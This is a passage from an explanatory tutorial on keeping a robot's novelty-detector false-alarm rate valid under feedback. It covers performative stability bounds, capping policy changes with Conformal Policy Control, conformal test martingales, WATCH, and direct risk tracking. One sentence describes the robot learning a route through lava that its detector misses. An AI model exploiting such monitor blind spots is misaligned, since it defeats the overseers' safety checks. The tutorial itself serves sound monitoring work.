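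When L is below 1, repeated retraining brings the predictor closer to the stable point. In the simplest version of the theory, each round multiplies the distance by L, apart from sampling error. At L = 0.5, seven rounds reduce it to less than 1% of its starting value, while at L = 0.9 this takes 44 rounds. The designer then fixes the predictor and calibrates it on fresh data. If the predictor is still a distance ε from the stable point, coverage there is at most L × ε below target. With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.04, a 5% error rate could rise to 7%. This follows from the total variation bound, because the two data distributions are at most L × ε apart.

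Alice has to adapt the theory before she can use it. Mahrous and Di Pietro assume that the data depend on the predictor but not on the threshold calibrated afterwards. This is true for Alice if the alarm only writes to a log. If Rob turns back at alarms, the final calibration changes the threshold, which changes the data again, so she has to include the threshold in what must be stable. Mahrous and Di Pietro also describe *Performative Risk Control*, a 2025 method by Li and colleagues that is closer to her situation in this respect, because it calibrates a single threshold whose value affects the data.

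A stable point can also be bad. If Rob has learned to use a route through lava that the detector misses, retraining and recalibrating may not change its behaviour.

### Why strong feedback can make a guarantee impossible

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee useful coverage at the stable point for every system with a sensitivity of L. A method could always reach the target coverage by predicting that any outcome is possible, which for a novelty detector means setting an infinite threshold. They therefore require the method to rule out at least one outcome some of the time.

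The proof uses two imaginary worlds, each with a single yes-or-no outcome. The predictor is a number θ, the predicted probability of "yes", which influences the outcome.

1. In the upward world, the true probability of "yes" is always slightly higher than θ, by an amount ε, until it reaches a ceiling of 1 − ε. In the downward world it is lower by ε, until it reaches a floor of ε. Moving θ by one percentage point moves the true probability by at most one point, so L is 1 in both worlds.
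2. Retraining sets θ to the observed frequency. In the upward world this pushes θ up a little each time, and the stable point is 1 − ε. In the downward world the stable point is ε.
3. At any given θ, the two worlds differ by at most 2ε. If ε is small enough compared with 1/n, then n observations can't reliably tell them apart, however the designer chooses θ along the way.
4. At the stable point of the upward world, almost every outcome is "yes", so a useful prediction with 90% coverage has to be "yes". In the downward world it has to be "no". A method that can't tell the worlds apart will sometimes give the wrong answer or else allow both outcomes.

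Suppose the designer has 1,000 observations and ε is 0.0001. At θ = 0.5, the upward world produces 500.1 "yes" outcomes on average and the downward world 499.9, while chance moves the count by about 16. More data would help here, but for any amount of data there is a smaller ε that makes the difference too small to detect.

The result covers the worst case, so a system with L above 1 may still behave well. It also applies only to the stable point, which retraining from θ = 0.5 with ε = 0.0001 would take about 5,000 rounds to reach. For the next few rounds, the designer could calibrate on fresh data under the current predictor. The theorem matters to Alice if she wants one threshold that will still hold once retraining reaches the stable point.

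She also can't apply the cut-off of 1 directly to her threshold. In the proof, the predictor is a probability, so its scale is fixed. Novelty scores have no fixed scale, and multiplying them all by ten would divide L by ten without weakening the feedback. She would do better to measure how far the recalibrated threshold moves when the old one moves by one unit, which was 0.5 in the first example of Rob's thresholds. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use κ to limit the same quantity. Alice could estimate this movement by running Rob with thresholds of 1 and 1.2. If the 95th percentile of familiar scores is 1.1 with the lower threshold and 1.15 with the higher one, the estimate is 0.25.

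If the feedback is too strong, Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend limiting how much the predictor affects decisions, because collecting more data won't solve the problem. Rob could slow down at an alarm instead of turning back. Where ignoring an alarm is safe, Alice could also have Rob respond to alarms in only a random half of its episodes, which would halve the sensitivity of the data to the threshold.

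### How much data the feedback costs

When L is below 1, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy at the stable point grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². Compared with a system that doesn't react, this means four times as much data at L = 0.5 and a hundred times as much at L = 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro call this increase the price of performativity.

Feedback magnifies small errors. Suppose the true probability of an outcome is a + Lθ. At the stable point, θ equals this probability, so θ = a/(1 − L). With L = 0.9, an error of one percentage point in a moves the stable point by ten points. The designer therefore has to estimate the value of a ten times more precisely, which takes about a hundred times as much data. The researchers' method for the most general case, which assumes less about how the predictor learns, can need 1/(1 − L)³ times as much data, or a thousand times as much at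 L = 0.9.

In simulations with L between 0 and 0.7, getting within two percentage points of the target took roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97 observations. That is about 200 without feedback (L = 0) and 525 at L = 0.5. The total grew about two and a half times, rather than four times, because the constant 97 does not depend on L.

Alice needs the extra data to find the stable point, so she shouldn't multiply her minimum of 19 calibration scores by these factors. An ordinary threshold set with 19 scores from the current policy has the correct average false-alarm rate, even if the system reacts strongly to policy changes.

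Mahrous and Di Pietro also tested their method on a public credit-scoring dataset, to which they added simulated applicants who change their features in response to the model. As the applicants reacted more strongly, the coverage of a threshold calibrated on the original data fell well below its 90% target. Retraining and then calibrating on fresh data kept coverage close to 90%, but made the prediction intervals much wider. In a novelty detector, the equivalent of wider intervals would be a higher threshold, which would miss more novel cases.

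### Capping the policy change

*Conformal Policy Control* fixes the risk a user will accept and uses calibration to determine how far the new policy may depart from a safe one. Reinforcement learning engineers already limit policy changes, for example by penalising a new policy for differing from the old one. They usually have to set the strength of the limit by trial and error, because a penalty of, say, 0.1 doesn't correspond to any particular rate of accidents.

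The method needs a safe policy whose risk is known to be acceptable and a new policy optimised for reward. It caps the ratio between the probabilities that the two policies give to an action. If the cap is β, the combined policy chooses each action with probability proportional to

the smaller of π_new(action | state) and β × π_safe(action | state)

A very small cap reproduces the safe policy, and a very large one leaves the new policy unchanged. No cap allows an action that the safe policy never takes. This avoids a problem with reweighting, which can leave the alarm silent when Rob does something for which there are no old data.

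Alice can apply this to false alarms by keeping her old threshold and counting each false alarm as a loss of 1. In the building example, the update raised the side room's share of visits from 10% to 60%. Suppose the old policy is the safe one, Rob chooses once per visit between the corridor and the room, and Alice will accept a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Cap β | Share of visits to the room | False-alarm rate |
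|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 20% | 8% |
| 2 | 33% | 12% |
| 3 | 43% | 15% |
| 6 | 60% | 20% |

Alice doesn't know the last column in advance, so she estimates it from data collected under the safe policy. In this example, she has 900 corridor visits with 18 false alarms and 100 room visits with 32 false alarms. She starts with the smallest cap and increases it step by step. For each cap, she reweights the old visits by their likelihood ratios and calculates the average loss. She includes the next visit in this average, giving it the largest weight it could have and counting it as a false alarm. She stops as soon as the average exceeds 10% and uses the previous cap.

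In this example the cap is about 1.39. Rob then goes into the room on 26% of visits instead of 60%, and the false-alarm rate is about 9.7%. The threshold has not changed, so the detector is as sensitive as before. Alice gives up some of the improvement the new policy would have brought rather than accept more misses. She also has to accept a false-alarm rate above 5%, because at a tolerance of 5% even the safe policy would fail the check once she assumes a false alarm on the next visit.

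Rob can follow the capped policy by rejection sampling. It draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability β × π_safe/π_new, or always if this is more than 1. If it rejects the action, it draws again. With a cap of 1.39, Rob accepts 23% of draws to enter the room and all draws to stay in the corridor, and it needs fewer than two draws per choice on average. Rejection sampling is useful when there are too many possible actions to list, as with a language model that writes whole sentences, because it doesn't require adding up the probabilities of all of them.

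### Choosing a policy on the data that judge it

Reweighting gives a valid threshold for a new policy if Alice chose the policy independently of the calibration data. If she instead estimates the risk of many policies on the same data and picks the boldest one that seems safe, she tends to pick one whose estimated risk is too low. Suppose 20 candidate policies each have a true false-alarm rate of 11%, and each has a 20% chance of an estimate below the 10% limit. If the estimates were independent, at least one policy would pass about 99% of the time. The researchers compare this to the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the best estimate to turn out worse than estimated.

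Conformal risk control, a 2024 extension of conformal prediction, already lets users use the calibration data to choose a setting, provided a more cautious setting never increases any loss. Its proof starts with the setting Alice would choose if she knew all n + 1 losses, including the new one. That setting is the same whichever point is new, so by exchangeability the new point's expected loss is at most α. Alice doesn't know the new loss, so she assumes the worst possible value when choosing her actual setting. The actual setting is therefore at least as cautious, and the new point's loss can't be higher under it.

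The last step fails if a more cautious setting can increase the loss, as it can when the loss is the share of alarms that are false. If a threshold produces three correct alarms and one false alarm, that share is 25%. Raising the threshold might remove two of the correct alarms and leave the false one, which would increase the share to 50%. A policy cap can have the same problem. A lower cap keeps Rob out of one room, but Rob may then spend more time in another place with even more false alarms.

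*Conformal Policy Control* repairs the proof in two parts. The search starts from the most cautious setting and stops at the first failure, so every setting more cautious than the chosen one has also passed. This alone is not sufficient, so the researchers also measure how much the chosen setting depends on any single data point. If replacing one point changes the setting by ε on average, and the loss changes by at most K per unit of the setting, the expected loss is at most α + Kε.

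Users often don't know K, because it depends on the environment. For policy caps, the method avoids this problem because the smoothness it needs is a property of the agent's own policy, and the cap ensures it. The bound on the expected loss becomes

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where B is the largest possible loss and ε is now the average relative change in the cap. With α = 10%, B = 1 and a cap that changes by 1% when one point is replaced, the limit is 10.9%. So the guarantee is slightly weaker than α, by an amount that depends on how stable the choice of cap is. Angelopoulos independently published a related result for non-monotonic losses in 2026, with a different stability condition.

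The bound also assumes exact weights. When an agent has gone through several policies, as any agent that keeps learning does, these weights involve every possible ordering of the data. The researchers therefore treat all the past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples, so the exact guarantee does not apply to their practical version.

### Results so far

The first experiment in *Conformal Policy Control* tested the new version of conformal risk control without a policy cap. The method removed claims whose confidence score was too low from the answers a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, had given to medical questions. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. Over 25 random splits of the data, the method kept this share at or below every target tested. It also retained at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more.

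The second experiment used the policy cap in active learning with three datasets on robot-arm movements, aircraft-wing noise and healthcare use. A model selected new training examples for which its predictions were uncertain, and the researchers marked some examples as forbidden. The cap kept the rate of forbidden choices at the 20% target while the model's prediction error fell, in some cases lower than it did without the cap.

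In the third experiment, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed 32-symbol sequences in an artificial task designed to resemble protein design. More than 80% of its proposals soon broke the task's rules when there was no cap, but a cap let the researchers control this rate directly. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final results than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In an additional test on a two-dimensional optimisation problem, the capped method stayed well below the 40% tolerance, while a standard method exceeded it at all three settings the researchers tried.

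These results show that capping a policy can control risk without necessarily reducing performance. But the tolerances in the policy experiments ranged from 20% to more than 60%, far above the 5% that Alice wants. The only consequence of a forbidden proposal in these tasks was a wasted attempt. None of the experiments involved an agent moving through an environment where one action determines what it encounters next.

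### When actions change later states

The theory behind the policy cap assumes that the distribution of contexts, the situations in which the agent has to act, stays the same. The old and new data then differ only in how the agent chooses its actions, and its action probabilities are known. The assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that answers unrelated questions but wrong for the individual steps of a robot's episode.

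In the earlier example, Rob made one choice per visit, and Alice counted any false alarm in the room against the decision to go in. Suppose she instead calibrates on single steps. Rob decides at the door, but the false alarms occur later, when it is inside. If the safe and new policies behave the same way in the room, the steps there all have a weight of 1. The steps at the door have different weights but rarely raise alarms. The estimated false-alarm rate therefore stays close to 5% for every cap, and Alice would allow the new policy in full, which would raise the true rate to 20%.

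The assumption can hold if Alice treats a whole episode as one action, with the starting state as its context and a loss of 1 if the episode contains a false alarm. This works for an agent that commits to a full plan, like the car, because it can reject a plan and draw another before it moves. An agent that decides step by step can't reject an episode it has already completed. It could cap each step separately, but small differences at each step add up over a long episode, as with any policy change.

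A cruder limit avoids these difficulties. Before each episode, Rob chooses a policy at random, with a 5% chance of choosing the new one. The false-alarm rate for episodes under the old policy remains at most 5%. Even if every episode under the new policy raised a false alarm, the overall rate would be at most 0.95 × 5% + 5%, or 9.75%. If Alice supervises the new-policy episodes and keeps the alarm silent in them, they can also serve as calibration data. After 400 episodes in total, she would have about 20 under the new policy, enough to set a first threshold for it.

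## Testing during deployment whether the calibration still holds

Each repair so far relies on assumptions about Rob's data that Alice can test while Rob runs. To find out whether the false-alarm rate is still 5%, she has to look at many p-values together, because the novelty alarm checks one state at a time and 5% of familiar states set it off even when the calibration is perfect. If new data are exchangeable with the calibration data, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Thirteen p-values of 0.07 in a row would therefore be strong evidence that something has changed, even though none of them would raise an alarm at the 5% level. A single p-value of 0.001 would raise an alarm but reveal little about the calibration, because one familiar state in 1,000 gets a p-value that low.

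Ordinary statistical tests don't suit this job, because Alice wants to check continually. If she ran a fresh test at the 1% level every day and nothing had changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 days would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a similar problem in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using a standard confidence bound that is wrong 10% of the time when checked once. Under continuous checking, the share of runs in which the bound had been wrong at least once quickly rose above 10%.

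### Betting against uniform p-values

A conformal test martingale avoids this problem by betting on the p-values. Alice starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each p-value arrives, she picks a betting function that is never negative and averages 1 between 0 and 1. When the p-value arrives, she multiplies her wealth by the function's value at that point. Under the rules in *Testing randomness* (2019), she may base each bet on earlier p-values, but not on the one she is betting on.

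If the p-values are independent and uniform, the game is fair, meaning that the bettor's expected wealth after the next bet equals her current wealth, whichever function she picks. A process with this property is called a martingale. If the p-values are not uniform, a good bet makes her wealth grow, so her wealth measures the evidence against the calibration.

One simple betting function is 1 − (p − 0.5), which increases the bettor's wealth when the p-value p is below 0.5. A p-value of 0.02 multiplies her wealth by 1.48, while a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Twelve p-values of 0.02 in a row multiply it by 1.48^12, or about 110.

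By Ville's inequality, the probability that wealth ever reaches c in a fair game that starts with a stake of 1 is at most 1/c. If Alice declares the calibration broken when her wealth reaches 100, her chance of ever doing so wrongly is at most 1%, however long she plays. To see why, suppose she stops betting when she reaches 100. Her expected wealth is still 1, because stopping early doesn't make a fair game profitable. If more than 1% of games reached 100, those games alone would push the average above 1.

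This limit covers the worst case, and the true probability is often much lower. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows how to set a lower threshold for a fixed number of steps. Alice could have a computer play her betting strategy on uniform random numbers in 99 games of 1,000 steps each and record the highest wealth in each game. The conformal formula then puts the 1% threshold at the highest of the 99 maxima. This threshold holds only for 1,000 steps, whereas a threshold of 100 holds for any number of steps.

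### How slowly a mild shift shows up

Suppose a policy update makes small p-values more common, so that the probability density of the p-values falls linearly as p goes from 0 to 1. The table shows how the bet 1 − (p − 0.5) performs with a starting wealth of 1 for shifts of different sizes.

| Average p-value | False-alarm rate at the 5% threshold | Typical change in wealth per step | Steps to reach 100 |
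|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 9.8% | +14% | about 35 |
| 0.42 | 7.4% | +4.4% | about 110 |
| 0.45 | 6.4% | +0.8% | about 610 |
| 0.47 | 6% | −1% | wealth shrinks |
| 0.50 (no shift) | 5% | −4.4% | wealth shrinks |

In the fourth row the bet is too steep, so the losses on large p-values outweigh the gains on small ones. The best bet for that shift is 1 − 0.4(p − 0.5), which takes about 690 steps to reach 100. Even with the best bet, halving a small shift roughly quadruples the time to detect it.

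A late change is harder to detect because Alice loses money before it happens. After 1,000 steps without a change, her wealth with the original bet is typically around 10⁻²⁰. She would then need about 127 p-values of 0.02 in a row to reach 100, instead of twelve. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the detection delay of standard conformal martingales can grow in proportion to the time before the change.

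They solve this by starting a new game at every step with a small share of the original stake. The shares add up to at most 1, so the limit on false results still holds. If the share of the k-th game is proportional to 1/k^1.1, the game that starts after 1,000 steps gets only about 0.005% of the original stake, but that amount still grows past 100 after 38 p-values of 0.02. In one of their simulations, restarting cut the median delay by a factor of up to about 350. For independent data with a single abrupt change, they prove that the delay of their full method grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change.

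If Alice can tolerate an occasional false result, she can give every new game a full stake. The limit then applies to the average run length, which is the average number of steps before a false result. With a threshold of 20,000, this average is at least 20,000. She detects changes sooner, but she will eventually get a false result even if nothing changes.

### Reusing one calibration set

The game is fair only if the p-values are independent as well as uniform. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that exchangeable data give independent p-values when Alice compares each new score with all earlier scores, including those collected since deployment. But after a change, the comparison set also takes in the new scores, which makes the change harder to detect. Suppose she has 200 familiar scores and then Rob enters a place where every score is higher. The first p-values there are close to 0, but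 after 200 steps the next one can be anywhere between 0 and about 0.5.

Comparing every new score with the same fixed calibration set gives p-values that are each valid but not independent. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (2023) describes such p-values as draws from an urn. With 19 calibration scores, the urn starts with 20 balls of different colours, and one colour stands for an alarm at the 5% level. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The chance of a false alarm is 1/20 at first, but it is 2/21 after one false alarm and 3/22 after two in a row. The chance rises because each false alarm makes it more likely that the calibration scores happened to be low.

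Over a long run, a bettor can exploit this. About one in ten sets of 199 calibration scores gives a true false-alarm rate above 7%. If the rate is 7% and Alice bets on that rate, her wealth reaches 100 after about 1,200 familiar states, although neither Rob nor the building has changed. The result is still useful because it correctly shows that her false-alarm rate is too high, but the cause is the small calibration set, not a change in the data.

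Dependence between scores causes worse errors. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that forecast 96 steps ahead, where consecutive forecasts share 95 of the 96 values used to score them. In simulations where nothing changed, wealth passed the 5% threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each forecast was scored on separate values, but in 58 or 59 when the values overlapped. Keeping only every 96th score restored the guarantee when the scoring model was exactly right. If Alice smooths her novelty score over several seconds, consecutive scores overlap in the same way. Even without smoothing, states within an episode depend on each other, so she should bet on one score per episode.

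### Allowing for a policy update

An ordinary martingale tests exchangeability, so it grows even after an update that only sends Rob into the familiar side room more often. If Alice also bets on large p-values, the martingale can grow after an update that keeps Rob in the corridor and reduces false alarms.

WATCH, a method from Prinster and colleagues, replaces the ordinary p-values with weighted ones. With weights of 0.44 for the corridor and 6 for the room, the p-values under the new policy are uniform again, so the bettor's wealth should not grow. If it does, either the scores within a place have changed or the weights are wrong. WATCH also applies to prediction models, where nobody announces when the inputs will shift.

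1. The main martingale starts with equal weights. It bets on how well the model's predictions match the outcomes.
2. A second martingale bets on the inputs alone, using their distance from the nearest known examples as the score.
3. When the second martingale passes a preset level, the adaptation phase begins. A classifier learns to tell old inputs from new ones, and its output supplies the weights for the main martingale. WATCH updates the classifier after each observation but stops adding to the calibration set.
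4. The main martingale raises an alarm if its wealth passes a separate threshold.

These martingales are the two monitors from the sepsis example, and both grow when the inputs have moved beyond what the old data cover.

WATCH needs an extra rule to detect that case, because a point outside the old data can receive nearly all the weight and so prevent an alarm. If the point's share of the weight is at least α, WATCH leaves that weight out of the p-value. In the loading bay, the p-value would then be close to 0, which counts as evidence against the calibration. The rule deliberately makes these p-values too small, so Ville's inequality doesn't strictly apply to them.

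Fixing the calibration set in step 3 also makes the p-values dependent. Prinster and colleagues offer two options. Users can draw a new calibration set for each test point, which takes far more data, or accept that they are also testing whether the calibration set is large enough to represent the true distribution of scores.

Alice knows when she updates the policy, so she doesn't need the second martingale to start the adaptation phase. If she has recorded the action probabilities, she may not need the classifier either, which helps because a poor classifier can cause false results. In one simulation, logistic regression couldn't separate the old and new inputs, and the main martingale raised an alarm. With a neural network as the classifier, the method adapted to the same shift without an alarm.

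### When the order of past data matters

Prinster and colleagues originally claimed that correct weights were enough to make the p-values independent. They later found a gap in the proof while reviewing it with an AI model, Claude Opus 5, and added an assumption called bag sufficiency. It requires each new observation to be independent of the order of the past observations, given the unordered collection of their values (the "bag").

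Their counterexample has three observations, which could be Rob's first three episodes. Rob tosses a coin to choose the corridor or the room for each of the first two. If the two places differ, the third episode is in the same place as the second. If they are the same, Rob tosses the coin again. With correct weights, each p-value is uniform by itself, but when the second p-value is below 0.5, the third averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. A player who bets 1 − (p − 0.5) on the third p-value only in those cases gains an average of 8.3% per bet, even though the weights are right and nothing has changed.

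Bag sufficiency holds if episodes are independent, as they are under a frozen policy or a schedule of updates that Alice fixed in advance. It can also hold for a learning agent whose behaviour depends only on how often it has visited each place. It fails for most reinforcement learning agents, because their policy depends on the order of their experiences. It also fails when the data points are single states within an episode. Alice can therefore use weighted martingales to monitor an agent between policy updates, but not one that never stops learning.

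### Detection delays in experiments

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on 33,005 records of medical expenses, 17,379 of bike rentals and 21,263 of superconductors. They first shifted the inputs mildly, for example towards younger and better-educated patients or colder and windier days. The ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms on all three datasets, while the weighted one adapted to the shifts and did not.

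They then changed the relationship between inputs and outcomes, starting 100 observations after deployment, and measured how long each method took to detect the change. They included the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which tracks a model's error rate directly. The first three methods in the table had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the two restarted versions had an average run length of 20,000. The delays are in observations, averaged over 200 random seeds.

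| Method | Medical expenses | Bike rentals | Superconductors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary martingale | 115 | 192 | 170 |
| Weighted martingale | 116 | 190 | 173 |
| Direct tracking | 537 | 603 | 803 |
| Weighted martingale, restarted | 102 | 156 | 143 |
| Direct tracking, restarted | 111 | 154 | 193 |

Weighting barely slowed detection. Direct tracking took three to five times as long to detect a change without restarts, but with restarts it was about as fast on the bike data and only slightly slower on medical expenses. It also needed much more computation, averaging 82 to 216 seconds per run, compared with less than one second for the restarted martingale.

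On corrupted images, the weighted martingale raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary one. It also detected the most severe corruptions sooner, after 130 images instead of 170 on one dataset, but missed slightly more of the mildest ones. All these experiments used separate records that the model's predictions did not affect. The results support using WATCH after an update to a frozen policy, with one score per episode, but none of the experiments tested it on an agent.

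### Tracking false alarms directly

Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether a model's error rate has risen by more than a tolerance the user chooses. They compute an upper confidence bound on the old error rate from held-out data, and a lower bound on the current rate that stays valid however often it is checked. They issue a warning when the lower bound on the current rate exceeds the upper bound on the old rate by more than the tolerance. If each bound fails with probability at most 0.5%, the chance of ever giving a false warning is at most 1%. Their method requires independent data, but one version allows the data's distribution to drift.

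Alice can count each false alarm as an error and test whether the error rate exceeds a fixed ceiling of 7%, so she doesn't have to estimate the old rate. A suitable bet multiplies her wealth by 2.86 after a false alarm and by 0.86 after any other step. On average, the bet leaves her wealth unchanged if the true rate is 7% and reduces it if the rate is lower. If the true rate is 20%, her wealth reaches 100 after about 51 steps. If it is 8%, even the best bet takes about 6,300 steps. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives the same general pattern for this kind of test, with an expected delay that depends inversely on how much the error rate has risen.

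This bet doesn't require exchangeability. Her wealth can't grow on average as long as the chance of a false alarm at each step, given everything so far, is at most 7%. A long visit to the side room, where the chance is 32%, would break that condition even if the overall rate were still 5%. Counting episodes with a false alarm, rather than steps with one, makes the test less sensitive to where Rob is.

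Direct tracking takes more work because someone has to check the alarms, but it measures what Alice cares about. An ordinary martingale would grow in the loading bay even though the alarms there are correct, while the direct measure would not. Podkopaev and Ramdas found a similar gap between visible change and harm when they tested a handwritten-digit classifier on corrupted images. Of the corruptions they tried, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest.

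However, direct tracking can't detect a policy that settles just below the threshold, because such a policy triggers no alarms. The thirteen p-values of 0.07 would leave the error count at zero but raise a martingale's wealth above 100. Alice could use a martingale to decide when to investigate and direct tracking to decide whether false alarms have become too frequent.

### What to do when the test fires

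Alice should first freeze Rob's policy so that the data stop shifting while she investigates, though this doesn't make the old threshold valid again. She should then inspect the states with unusual scores and decide whether she trusts the reward there.

If the places are familiar and safe, she can gather fresh calibration data under the frozen policy and set a new threshold as before. She shouldn't reuse the episodes that triggered the test, because they were selected partly for their extreme scores and would bias the new threshold.

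If the states look dangerous, or she can't supervise Rob while it collects data, she can go back to the last policy she calibrated. Its threshold is immediately valid again if the building hasn't changed. Going back also helps her identify the cause. If p-values under the old policy are uniform again, the update was probably responsible. If her wealth keeps growing in a new game, the building or the sensors have probably changed, and she needs new calibration data for the old policy too. For this, she must store each policy with its detector and threshold.

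She may also want to know which logs date from before the change. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) shows how to construct, once an alarm has been raised, a set of possible dates for the change that contains the true date with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In its simulations, requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm delayed detection but kept the set from growing when the change came later.

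Responding to alarms automatically can make errors worse. Han and colleagues tested an adaptive forecasting system in which an alarm reset part of the system. After a brief disturbance in weather data, errors grew out of control with two of the three forecasting models, and removing the reset prevented this. They also found that adaptation can hide a lasting change. Within 960 steps of such a change, a monitor of the original model's errors raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs, but a monitor of the adapted model's errors raised none. Alice should therefore keep an unchanged copy of the detector for testing, even if she retrains the one Rob uses.

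After recalibrating, she starts a new game with a stake of 1. Each game adds a 1% chance of a false alarm, so over 20 policy versions the total could reach 20%. To keep the total at 1%, she can give the k-th version a share 6/(π²k²) of that 1%, since these shares add up to 1. Her threshold would then be about 164 for the first version and 16,400 for the tenth. If every p-value were 0.02, she would need 25 in a row to reach the tenth version's threshold, compared with 14 for the first.
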